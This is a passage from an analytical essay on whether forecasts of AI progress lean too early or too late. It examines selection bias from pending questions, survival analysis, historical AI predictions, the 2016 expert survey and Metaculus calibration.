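The filter is less helpful when all the deadlines are far away. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. A strict filter would leave all these forecasts unscored until 2038. Lehmann suggests assuming how the probability is spread over the years, for instance as a constant yearly risk, or preferably asking forecasters for a probability for each year. The forecast then gives a probability of arrival by today, which can be scored without waiting for the deadline.

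Removing the surprisingly-early bias can uncover a real bias in the opposite direction. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) applied the filter to Metaculus and compared 775 questions about scheduled events with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the unscheduled ones only 17.1%. The gap remained after they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' predictions on the two kinds of event. According to their regression, an average forecaster gives an event with a 30% chance of happening 36.4% if it is unscheduled and 32.9% if it is scheduled.

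Hoga and Lehmann attribute this to impatience, since a high forecast on an event that comes early is rewarded early. They acknowledge that some other bias tied to unscheduled events could produce the same gap. Only 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events concerned AI, and the median forecast looked 118 days ahead, so the result may not carry over to AI milestones that are years away. If it does, an evaluator who scores only the milestones that have been reached would report underprediction by people who overpredict.

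### Counting the pending questions

Metaculus's AI questions show how much pending items matter. In 2021, 41 of them asked when some development would happen, and only seven had resolved. Six of those seven developments came before the community's median date, and five of the six came before the date by which the community had given them a 25% chance of happening. That looks like underprediction, although six out of seven is not statistically significant (sign test, p = 0.125).

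The other 34 questions change the picture. The community had given a distribution of dates for every question, so we can ask how many developments should have arrived by then. The table uses the forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, and the last column follows by arithmetic:

| Probability of arrival by 2021 | Questions | Arrived | Number expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
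| At least 75% | 5 | 2 | 3.8 to 5 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 | 0 to 7.5 |
| All | 41 | 7 | 5.8 to 16 |

Seven arrivals is towards the low end of the range we would expect from calibrated forecasts. The questions with low probabilities don't help much, because a forecast "below 25%" could mean 20% or 0.1%. Of the eleven developments given at least a 25% chance, four had arrived. If every probability was in the middle of its band, we should expect 7.1 arrivals, and a calibrated community would see four or fewer only 3% of the time. If every probability was at the bottom of its band, that chance rises to 20%.

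If anything, these questions suggest overprediction, the opposite of what the seven arrivals suggest, but the evidence is weak. Commenters on one of the five questions given at least a 75% chance argued that it should already have resolved. Counting it as an arrival would raise the 3% to 12%. All these calculations also assume that the questions are independent, which is unlikely for questions about AI.

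A question may also remain unresolved for administrative reasons. One person who wrote many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks and had still not done so 18 months later. An evaluator who treats "unresolved" as "hasn't happened" will overstate the community's tendency to overpredict. The only fix is to check each overdue question by hand.

### Survival analysis

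Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. In a study of how long patients live after a treatment, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that these patients live longer than the time observed. Such observations are called censored, and survival analysis methods use them rather than discarding them or treating them as deaths.

Each item contributes the probability of what we have observed about it. A milestone that arrived after *t* years contributes the probability density at *t*. One that is still pending after *c* years contributes the probability of waiting longer than *c*. Multiplying all the contributions gives the likelihood, and the best estimate is whatever makes the likelihood largest. For exponential waiting times, this leads to a simple formula:

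arrival rate = number of arrivals / total years waited by all items

In the example with 100 milestones, the 29 that arrived in the first five years took 2.36 years on average, or 68 years in total. The 71 pending ones have waited five years each, or 355 years in total. The rate is therefore 29 arrivals in 423 years of waiting, or 0.069 per year. The median wait is ln 2 divided by this rate, or 10.1 years, which is almost exactly right. Without the pending milestones, the rate would be 29/68 and the median only 1.6 years.

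To test a forecaster who gives a different distribution for every milestone, we can measure each wait on the forecaster's own scale. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to milestone *i* arriving within *t* years, its accumulated risk is

*H*ᵢ = −ln(1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ))

where *t*ᵢ is the time to arrival, or the time waited so far if the milestone is pending. With calibrated forecasts, the number of arrivals should be close to the sum of all the *H*ᵢ. Dividing the arrivals by this sum gives the pace of progress relative to the forecast, so a ratio above 1 means underprediction and a ratio below 1 means overprediction. For the perfect forecaster in the example, the ratio is 0.99. For the one whose medians should have been 20 years instead of 10, it is 0.50, which shows that milestones are arriving at half the forecast pace. The list of early arrivals made that forecaster look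 too cautious.

The precision of the ratio depends on the number of arrivals, *d*, regardless of how many items are pending. A rough 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96/√*d*) to the ratio multiplied by it. That factor is 1.4 with 29 arrivals and 2.1 with seven, as on Metaculus in 2021. Survival analysis therefore removes the bias from a short record, but the estimate is still imprecise when there are few arrivals.

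Lehmann notes that forecasting data don't quite fit survival analysis, which usually describes a population of patients or machine parts, because forecast questions can be about completely unrelated events. This is a good reason not to estimate one median wait for "AI milestones" in general, but it matters less for the ratio, which compares each milestone only with its own forecast.

The method also assumes that the reason an item is pending is unrelated to how soon it would have arrived. This holds when all items share an evaluation date, but not when a question-setter withdraws milestones that look hopeless, because the remaining milestones will tend to be those that arrive quickly.

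### Predictions that can only fail

For predictions of general AI, selection distorts the record in the opposite direction. General AI has no agreed arrival date, so evaluators can score a prediction only after its predicted date has passed, and they then count it as an overprediction. Predictions of later dates may turn out to be underpredictions, but evaluators can't score them yet. Every scored prediction is therefore an overprediction, regardless of the forecasters' skill.

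This applies to the most famous examples, such as Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed on either date. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services, some kinds of problem-solving, and work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI in the current sense.

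Another famous failed prediction may never have been made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

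Vague and cautious statements from the same period rarely appear in lists of failed predictions, because they haven't been proved wrong. John McCarthy, another founder, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". The information theorist Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Muehlhauser points out that most early AI publications gave no timescale, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

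Narrower milestones allow a fairer test because they can be reached. The ten-year chess forecast that Simon and Newell (1958) published in *Heuristic Problem Solving* came true about thirty years late, and we can measure that error because both the predicted and actual dates are known. They also forecast that a computer would write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value, but scoring this forecast requires deciding which critics count. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes this problem more generally: old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge and rarely come with probabilities. Which old forecasts get scored therefore depends partly on how clearly people worded them.

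### The database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a systematic collection of predictions instead of famous examples. The collection came from a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

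Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year assigned a 50% probability, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction was about somewhat weaker or stronger AI and gave no other date, he used its date unchanged.

Many statements were hard to convert into dates. Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data* mentions "within thirty years", which could be a range or an end date. The choice affects the signed error. Simon's "within twenty years" gives 1970 if we treat it as a range and take the midpoint, and 1980 if we treat it as an end date. Applying a midpoint rule to statements meant as deadlines makes them look like larger overpredictions than they were.

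By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. All 15 were overpredictions, because the predicted AI had not yet arrived and a prediction could fail only by being too early, while the other 80 could not yet be scored.

Armstrong and Sotala therefore relied mainly on comparisons that don't require knowing the outcome. Experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Predictions also tended to put AI 16 to 25 years away, as 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) did. The failed predictions showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no advantage over non-experts, and that anyone using AI timelines should greatly increase their uncertainty.

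Wide disagreement between predictions is mostly evidence of noise. If two predictions are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives, but we can't tell in which direction. Armstrong and Sotala also suspected that recent predictions shared the errors of the failed ones, because their waiting times looked so similar. This argument is weaker, because an interval that was too short in the past won't always be too short. People who said "twenty years" in 1960 were wrong, but the same answer given in 2010 could be right, or even too late.

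### Who got into the database

The database isn't a random sample of what people believed, either. The research group AI Impacts cleaned it, leaving 65 predictions, according to the group's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and survey results, which the original had counted as single predictions. It also added some missing predictions.

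According to Muehlhauser, 46 of these 65 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by the writer Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and the contractors who compiled the database were working with MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people from other circles would have found quite different predictions. The contractors found only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, so the database has almost nothing from the two decades after the early failures, when Muehlhauser thinks most experts had become cautious.

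Volunteered predictions also tend to give earlier dates than survey answers. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar groups of people. The survey median was later in about half of them, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and about the same in the rest. The group estimates the typical gap at around a decade, and a gap in this direction is what we'd expect if people with surprising views are more eager to publicise them. The comparison is rough because some categories contained only a handful of people, but a ten-year shift would be enough to make a set of public statements look biased even if the field's overall views were not.

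A 1972 survey reported by Donald Michie shows how much this could matter. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the original database contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The database recorded the survey as one prediction, so dozens of scientists got the same weight as one person with a strong opinion.

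Counting people instead of publications makes the early record look much less extreme. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012, the dates given by about a quarter of Michie's respondents had passed. The 50-year limit for those who answered 20 to 50 years passed in 2022, so the share is now about 59%. The median answer was 50 years. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, after 58 years, this answer would still be an overprediction, but a small one for such a distant event. Its log error would be −0.15, compared with −1.39 for the chess forecast.

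### How much overprediction the old record can establish

The evidence of overprediction is strongest for a few early researchers. AI Impacts found that the six earliest predictions in its version of the database all expected AI sooner than the overall median wait of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. This compares early predictions with later ones, not with an outcome, and AI Impacts doesn't appear to have chosen the comparison in advance. But the result is consistent with these predictions having turned out to be too early.

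How badly a prediction failed depends on how much uncertainty the forecaster stated. If Simon's twenty years were the median of an exponential distribution, the chance of waiting more than sixty years would be 12.5%, so the miss alone wouldn't show that the forecast was unreasonable. The mathematician I. J. Good was more specific, guessing in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century. If we read this as a lognormal distribution with about two thirds of the probability inside the range, the chance of waiting more than sixty years was less than 0.4%. Even someone who accepts the chatbots of the early 2020s as Good's artificial brain must conclude that he was too early, too confident or both.

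We can't multiply such probabilities across forecasters, though, because the 15 failed predictions all concern the same event and their errors are almost perfectly correlated. Some also came from the same people. In 1962 Good changed his predicted date to 1978, and in 1970 he changed it to about 1994, and both predictions failed.

For the same reason, the apparent bias of the whole database could reverse in a single year. In 2012, the record consisted of 15 overpredictions and no underpredictions. But half of Armstrong's 95 dates are 2030 or later, so if human-level AI arrived in 2029, at least half of the predictions would become underpredictions, and the record would be evenly split or lean towards underprediction.

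## Were the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 too early or too late?

In 2016, AI Impacts and collaborators at Oxford and Yale asked machine learning researchers how long AI would need to master 32 narrow tasks, from poker to folding laundry. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) answered in May and June. The respondents resembled a random sample of the non-respondents in seniority and country of origin. The organisers fixed the list of tasks in advance, so nobody could later pick out the predictions that suited an argument.

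Each researcher received four of the tasks at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the questions. Some respondents were asked how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others were asked how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could have done it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the forecast date for HLMI as 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in late 2024. These forecasts can't be scored yet.

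The table shows the median answers for eight tasks, in years from 2016, with the verdicts that Levermore gave in February 2023:

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
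| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Beat the fastest humans in a 5 km race, on two robot legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |

Between 24 and 52 people answered for each task, counting both versions of the question, so some of these medians probably come from only about a dozen answers. Replacing a few respondents could have moved those medians by years.

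### Ten tasks met, about nine expected

Levermore scored the survey about six and a half years after it took place. Because "feasible" means that a lab could do it within a year, he compared the forecasts for the first 5.5 years with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that they had met ten of the 32 tasks:

| Probability that the researchers gave to 5.5 years | Tasks | Met |
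|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The probabilities that Levermore estimated by eye within these bands add up to

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

If the tasks are independent, the variance is 4.88 and the standard deviation about 2.2. Ten tasks were met, which is only 0.3 standard deviations above the expected number, so the result is no sign of bias. Drawing straight lines between the stated dates, instead of estimating by eye, gives almost the same expected number, 9.2.

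Whether the researchers look unbiased or too cautious depends on who judges the tasks, because the verdicts on which tasks have been met are much less certain than the arithmetic. Levermore's own 90% range for the number met is 7 to 15. Seven would be one standard deviation below the expected number, and if the researchers were calibrated, a count that low or lower would occur about a fifth of the time. Fifteen would be two and a half standard deviations above it. A count that high or higher would occur only about 1% of the time, so it would be good evidence of underprediction.

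The true number may have been above ten. The survey asked what a well-funded lab could do if it chose to, but Levermore could count only what labs had done and disclosed, and he acknowledges that this probably makes his count conservative. For example, the researchers gave a 90% chance of superhuman play at Angry Birds by 2022. That didn't happen, possibly more because labs lacked interest than because the task was difficult.

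The test also assumes that the tasks are independent, and they clearly weren't. The writer Scott Alexander went through the same list in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and reports that ChatGPT, released in late November 2022, met five of the tasks at once. All five are among Levermore's ten. If Levermore had scored the tasks a few weeks before the release, he would have found about five met when 8.5 were expected, and the researchers would have seemed to overpredict. The difference would not have been statistically significant, though, since calibrated forecasters would see five or fewer about 9% of the time.

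If the outcomes of every two of the 32 tasks had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of tasks met would double to 4.4. The count of 15 would then be only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which is consistent with no bias or with a fairly large bias in either direction.

### Early and late misses

Alexander judged that the same ten tasks had been met and added the history essay, which he dated to 2023. He compared his dates with the median forecasts and found that six tasks were met earlier than forecast and six were met later or were overdue, "showing no consistent bias".

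This balance is partly due to timing. All six early tasks had median dates in 2026, so in 2023 they could only be early or pending. A fairer comparison uses only the eight tasks whose median dates lay within Levermore's 5.5 years. Labs had achieved four: poker, factual questions, sorting long lists, and grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects. They had not achieved the other four, which were Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. This even split shows no lean in either direction, but eight tasks could reveal only a very strong one.

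Alexander was also impressed that only one task, Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the researchers' 10% and 90% dates. But only three of the 90% dates had passed by early 2023, so only three tasks could have missed the range by being late. Of the 28 tasks with a 10% date within five years, none was achieved before that date, by his dating. If the researchers were calibrated, about three should have been, and the chance of none was about 5%. If anything, the researchers expected slightly too much progress in the first few years.

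### Shifting and shuffling the dates

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than always saying 50%. The table gives the results of Levermore's shift test. The last column repeats it without his rounding, using probabilities read off straight lines between the stated dates (starting from zero in 2016 and staying at 90% after the last date):

| Change to the forecast waiting times | Levermore's score | Score without rounding |
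|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the first score.)

Levermore concluded that the researchers would have done worse if they had been more or less bullish. By the unrounded scores, shifting the forecasts by a factor of 1.5 in either direction does make them worse. But shifting them by a factor of 1.2 barely changes the scores, and with only 32 tasks, such small differences could easily be luck. The test would therefore miss a bias of a year or two in a ten-year forecast.

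Rounding affects the count test more than the Brier score. The rounded probabilities behind the Brier score add up to only 6.8 expected tasks, compared with the ten that were met. This gives an underprediction of about 1.6 standard deviations, most of it created by the rounding. Levermore thought his simplifications had worsened the Brier score by 5 to 10%, but the unrounded score is no better.

He also shuffled the forecasts, giving each task the dates the researchers had stated for another task. The score rose to 0.31. The shuffle tests whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. It can't detect a bias towards early or late dates, because it leaves the total amount of predicted progress unchanged.

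Comparing the researchers with a single shuffle overstates how well they ranked the tasks. With Levermore's rounded probabilities, the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about 11% of shuffles do at least as well as the researchers. Someone who gave every task the researchers' average probability, 29%, would also have scored 0.21 or 0.22. The researchers forecast the overall pace well, but the evidence that they could rank the tasks is weak.

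The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. It was 0.19 in the first version of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), but he then reversed two verdicts. He changed StarCraft from met to not met because no system had beaten the very best players at least half the time. He changed explaining a machine's moves in a game from not met to met because he decided that ChatGPT could do it. The number of tasks met stayed at ten. The entire change in the score came from the second task, because StarCraft had a rounded probability of 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met.

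### Too slow on text, too fast on robots

According to Levermore, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Dividing the tasks along these lines, with expected numbers from the straight-line probabilities, gives:

| Group | Tasks | Expected | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | 7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
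| All others | 15 | 3.4 | 4 |

The first group contains Python code, three kinds of question answering, the essay, a best-selling novel, and explaining game moves. If the tasks were independent and the researchers' forecasts were calibrated, there would be a less than 1% chance that five or more of these tasks would be met, and a less than 2% chance that at most one of the game and robot tasks would be.

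So the even overall record may hide two opposite biases, with predicted dates too late for text and too early for games and robots. The survey would then pass the count test, but its dates would be unreliable for both groups. Someone planning around robots would have needed to allow more time than the researchers predicted, and someone planning around chatbots less.

But the evidence for the split is weaker than these percentages suggest. Levermore noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and a long list of tasks can be divided in many ways, some of which will show a striking difference by chance. Four of the five successes with text and code came from ChatGPT. They show that one approach to AI worked much sooner than the researchers expected, which is closer to one surprise than to four. The problem of disclosure also affects the game tasks, because companies had less reason to keep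 working on Atari once they turned their attention to language models.

### The effect of the question

The survey asked some respondents in how many years a task would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others how likely it was to be feasible within a given number of years. The two versions should produce consistent forecasts, but respondents who gave probabilities tended to forecast later dates than those who gave years. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the median answer was ten years among respondents who gave years, while the others gave a median probability of 27.5% for the same ten years.

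AI Impacts describes this effect as consistent, but Levermore disagrees, and the individual tasks support him. For 15 tasks, the median even-chance date was exactly ten years away. The other respondents gave seven of these less than a 50% chance by then, five exactly 50%, and three more than 50%. The average was 42%. The effect is real overall but far from universal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that it appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

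A gap of this size can change which way the survey seems to be biased. The ten-year probabilities that some respondents stated directly add up to 12.9 tasks expected by mid-2026, while those implied by the other respondents' dates add up to 18.4. If the correct count were 16, the first group would have underpredicted and the second overpredicted, even though both were drawn from the same pool of researchers and asked about the same tasks in the same months. Neither difference would be statistically significant, but one of them would be if the count were 12 or 20.

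Levermore used only the answers in years, because the first dates in the other version were still three years away. His result therefore applies to the group that expected faster progress. If he could have scored the other group at the same point, the expected number of tasks met would probably have been lower, and the actual total of ten would have looked more like underprediction.

Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version produces more accurate forecasts, so they combined the two by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. By this method, 20 of the 32 tasks have an even chance of being feasible within ten years, compared with 28 in Levermore's table. For the eight tasks that make up the difference, including the 5 km race and the pop songs, whether the forecast has come due depends on how the answers are combined.

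### The same tasks in later surveys

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the same tasks again in the summer of 2022, with the same wording. According to Alexander, nine tasks came earlier than the new respondents expected and none came later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If AI researchers were simply well calibrated, the 2022 group should have done about as well as the 2016 group.

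The score of nine to nothing exaggerates the problem because the surprisingly-early bias was at its strongest when Alexander wrote in 2023. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been overdue.

The respondents' errors were still large. AI had already achieved three of the nine tasks before the survey. A poker program had beaten professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. This is an underprediction even without a deadline to judge it against, although respondents may have been confused by a question about something that had already happened. For the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, the median forecasts were between four and ten years away, but because one system achieved all five, they again count as little more than one surprise.

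Alexander suspects that respondents give similar waiting times whenever they are asked, and that the 2016 group was partly lucky. If waiting times had stayed the same, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between fixed waiting times and fixed dates. A group that keeps saying "ten years" will be too early at first, about right at some point, and too late when the technology is almost finished, so the direction of its bias depends on when we ask.

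The forecasts didn't drift steadily, though. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)* reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 survey's forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The 2023 respondents thus implied that the 2016 respondents had expected progress too soon. But the survey still included tasks that AI had already mastered, so the shift is better evidence of the later respondents' caution than of the accuracy of the 2016 dates.

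### Where the tasks stand in 2026

In Levermore's table, 28 of the 32 median dates are within ten years of the survey, so those 28 had all arrived by mid-2026. No one seems to have published a full rescoring since 2023, so any tally for 2026 is provisional, including the one here, which is ours and not Levermore's.

At least 11 tasks have been met, counting Levermore's ten and the history essay. The count could be much higher by now, since these verdicts are more than three years old and AI has improved greatly. If the tasks are independent, a final count from 14 to 23 would be compatible with no bias among the respondents who gave years, and a count from 8 to 17 would be compatible with no bias among those who gave probabilities. Only a count from 14 to 17 would be compatible with no bias in both groups.

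Several individual results are already settled. By Alexander's dating, AI reached the Python coding milestone about five years before the median forecast of 2026. It reached the essay milestone in 2023, when the median respondent expected it. The median forecast for laundry was late 2021, but robots could not do it in early 2023, so that forecast was too early even if they can do it now.

The overall direction of the misses depends on 12 tasks that labs had not met when Alexander wrote and whose median dates fell between 2023 and 2026. They include translation, reading aloud, pop songs, the 5 km race and LEGO. Adding them to his six early and six late tasks gives 24 misses. A sign test on these would reach the 5% level only if all 12 missed in the same direction. With 11 early and one late, the p-value would be 0.064. Twelve misses in the same direction seem unlikely for such a mixed list,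 so this test will probably never show a significant bias in either direction, whoever judges the tasks.

The largest error may be the forecast for the Putnam competition, which isn't on the list of due tasks. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best university students there by 2031 and an even chance by 2051. Those who answered in probabilities gave it 5% by 2026. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is for school pupils, so this doesn't establish that a system can match the best university students. But both contests set difficult problems with known solutions, and the survey required only that a leading lab could reach that level within a year.

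If the Putnam task was feasible by mid-2026, its log error is at least ln(35/10), or +1.25. That is almost as large as the 1957 chess forecast's −1.39, but in the opposite direction. It would barely change the result of the count test, because it would add only one task to the total, but it would move the average log error noticeably towards underprediction.

However, adding only the Putnam to such an average would be a mistake. Three other tasks also had median dates after 2026: translating a newly discovered language, writing a best-selling novel, and routinely proving publishable theorems. So far, each can only have been achieved early or still be pending, so an average that left out the unmet ones would again be biased toward tasks achieved surprisingly early.

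## Did the Metaculus community expect too much AI progress or too little?

The researchers in the 2016 survey gave their answers once, but Metaculus users can revise a forecast until the question closes. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Until November 2024, it also calculated a Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and adjusted for their typical errors.

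Because forecasts keep changing, evaluators must choose which ones to score. Many outcomes are obvious by the last day, so late forecasts tend to look accurate and unbiased. Three analyses from 2021 to 2023 used different forecasts: the one a quarter of the way through each question's life, the average over the whole time it was open, and the one when it closed. The analyses share some questions, so their results aren't independent. None scores Metaculus's forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which are still pending.

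### Yes-or-no questions

Metaculus refers readers interested in the direction of the community's errors to the forecaster Charles Dillon, who reviewed the site's 259 AI questions in 2021. Of these, 64 had resolved. Seven of those asked for a date, and the community seems to have underpredicted progress on them mainly because 34 similar questions were still pending. Another 41 asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. Dillon used the forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life and reversed three negatively worded questions so that "yes" always meant more progress.

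The community's probabilities for these 41 questions add up to 17.5 expected developments (43%), but only 11 (27%) happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated community would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The two-sided figure is 5%, right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is weaker than that because AI questions aren't independent.

The expected number of 17.5 uses the median forecast on each question. Using the lower quartile, the probability that a quarter of forecasters were at or below, reduces the expected number to 13.7 and raises the chance of 11 or fewer to 25%. The outcome would therefore not have been surprising to someone who was always more sceptical than most forecasters, but that doesn't make the community's forecast more accurate. Someone who was always at the upper quartile would have expected 21.2 developments,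 almost twice the actual number.

The average signed error was large, at −16 percentage points. By the error identity, subtracting 16 points from every forecast would have lowered the Brier score from 0.203 to about 0.178, ignoring that some forecasts would fall below zero.

The community may have overpredicted without overestimating AI's abilities, though. All these questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days. In that time, a question can resolve negatively because nobody tries to meet its conditions. This seems to explain some of the surprises. On one question, a system met the technical requirements, but its makers hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

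The community may also overpredict unscheduled events on every topic. If it does so by as much as Hoga and Lehmann estimated, this would explain perhaps 6 of the 16 points here. The rest could be specific to AI or due to chance.

Selection is unlikely to have created the overprediction, since the bias toward developments that came surprisingly early works in the opposite direction. The overdue questions that nobody had resolved are a bigger concern. If many of the developments in those questions had already happened, the gap between forecasts and outcomes could be much smaller.

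### Numerical questions

The other 16 resolved questions asked for a number, such as a test score or a count of papers. Progress was faster than the median forecast on eight of them and slower on eight. This even split doesn't rule out a lean in one direction, because 16 questions are enough to reveal only a strong one. A sign test would detect an 80:20 lean about 60% of the time and a 70:30 lean only 25% of the time.

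The width of the forecasts was a much clearer problem. The outcome of a calibrated forecast should fall in the middle half of the distribution, between the 25th and 75th percentiles, half of the time. Here it did so only twice in 16 questions. The chance of 14 or more falling outside is

(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 0.002

if the questions are independent. This is strong evidence of overconfidence. For bell-shaped forecasts, having only an eighth of outcomes in the middle half means that the distributions should have been about four times as wide. That estimate is very rough, but even the most favourable value compatible with the data (at the 95% level) would require making them a third wider.

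Eight outcomes fell in the fastest quarter of the forecast distribution and six in the slowest, where we should expect four in each. If the community were calibrated, eight or more would fall in the fastest quarter less than 3% of the time, so those eight alone could seem like good evidence that it expected too little progress. The six slow outcomes point in the other direction.

Both outcomes inside the middle half concerned the number of papers on a topic in a given year, which forecasters can predict fairly well by extending a trend. The other questions often involved several unknowns at once. One was about how many machines would reach a certain speed on Graph500, a supercomputer test, so forecasters had to guess how many machines could do it and whether people would keep submitting results. Another forecast failed badly because demand from bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics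 processors.

The even split also depends on how Dillon sorted the questions. He treated "slower progress" and "better for AI safety" as the same direction, which makes sense for a test score but is less obvious for some other measures. Reclassifying one question would change the split from eight and eight to nine and seven, which is still no evidence of bias.

### What the Brier scores leave out

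People have also argued about the community's accuracy on AI, mostly using Brier scores. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus ran with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, from December 2018 to December 2019. It had 100 questions and 2,700 predictions, and the average Brier score was an encouraging 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. Dillon's larger set of yes-or-no questions gave a worse score of 0.203.

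In 2023, a less flattering figure of 0.237 led to the claim that the community was barely better than chance. It came from the site's own track record page, filtered for the single category "artificial intelligence". Metaculus (2023) answered with a review of all its resolved AI questions, which it had filed under four categories. They comprised 64 yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts and 88 numerical questions with 13,683. Metaculus averaged each score over the whole time a question was open:

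| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | Score on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or all values equally likely | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The numerical score is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. A forecast distribution gives a probability that the outcome will be at most *x*, for every value of *x*. Each of these probabilities is a yes-or-no forecast, and the continuous ranked probability score averages their Brier scores, so lower is again better.

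Metaculus was right that a score of 0.207 isn't "near chance". Even a forecaster who knows the true probability *p* of every event expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance. When Metaculus simulated the 64 questions assuming its community was perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

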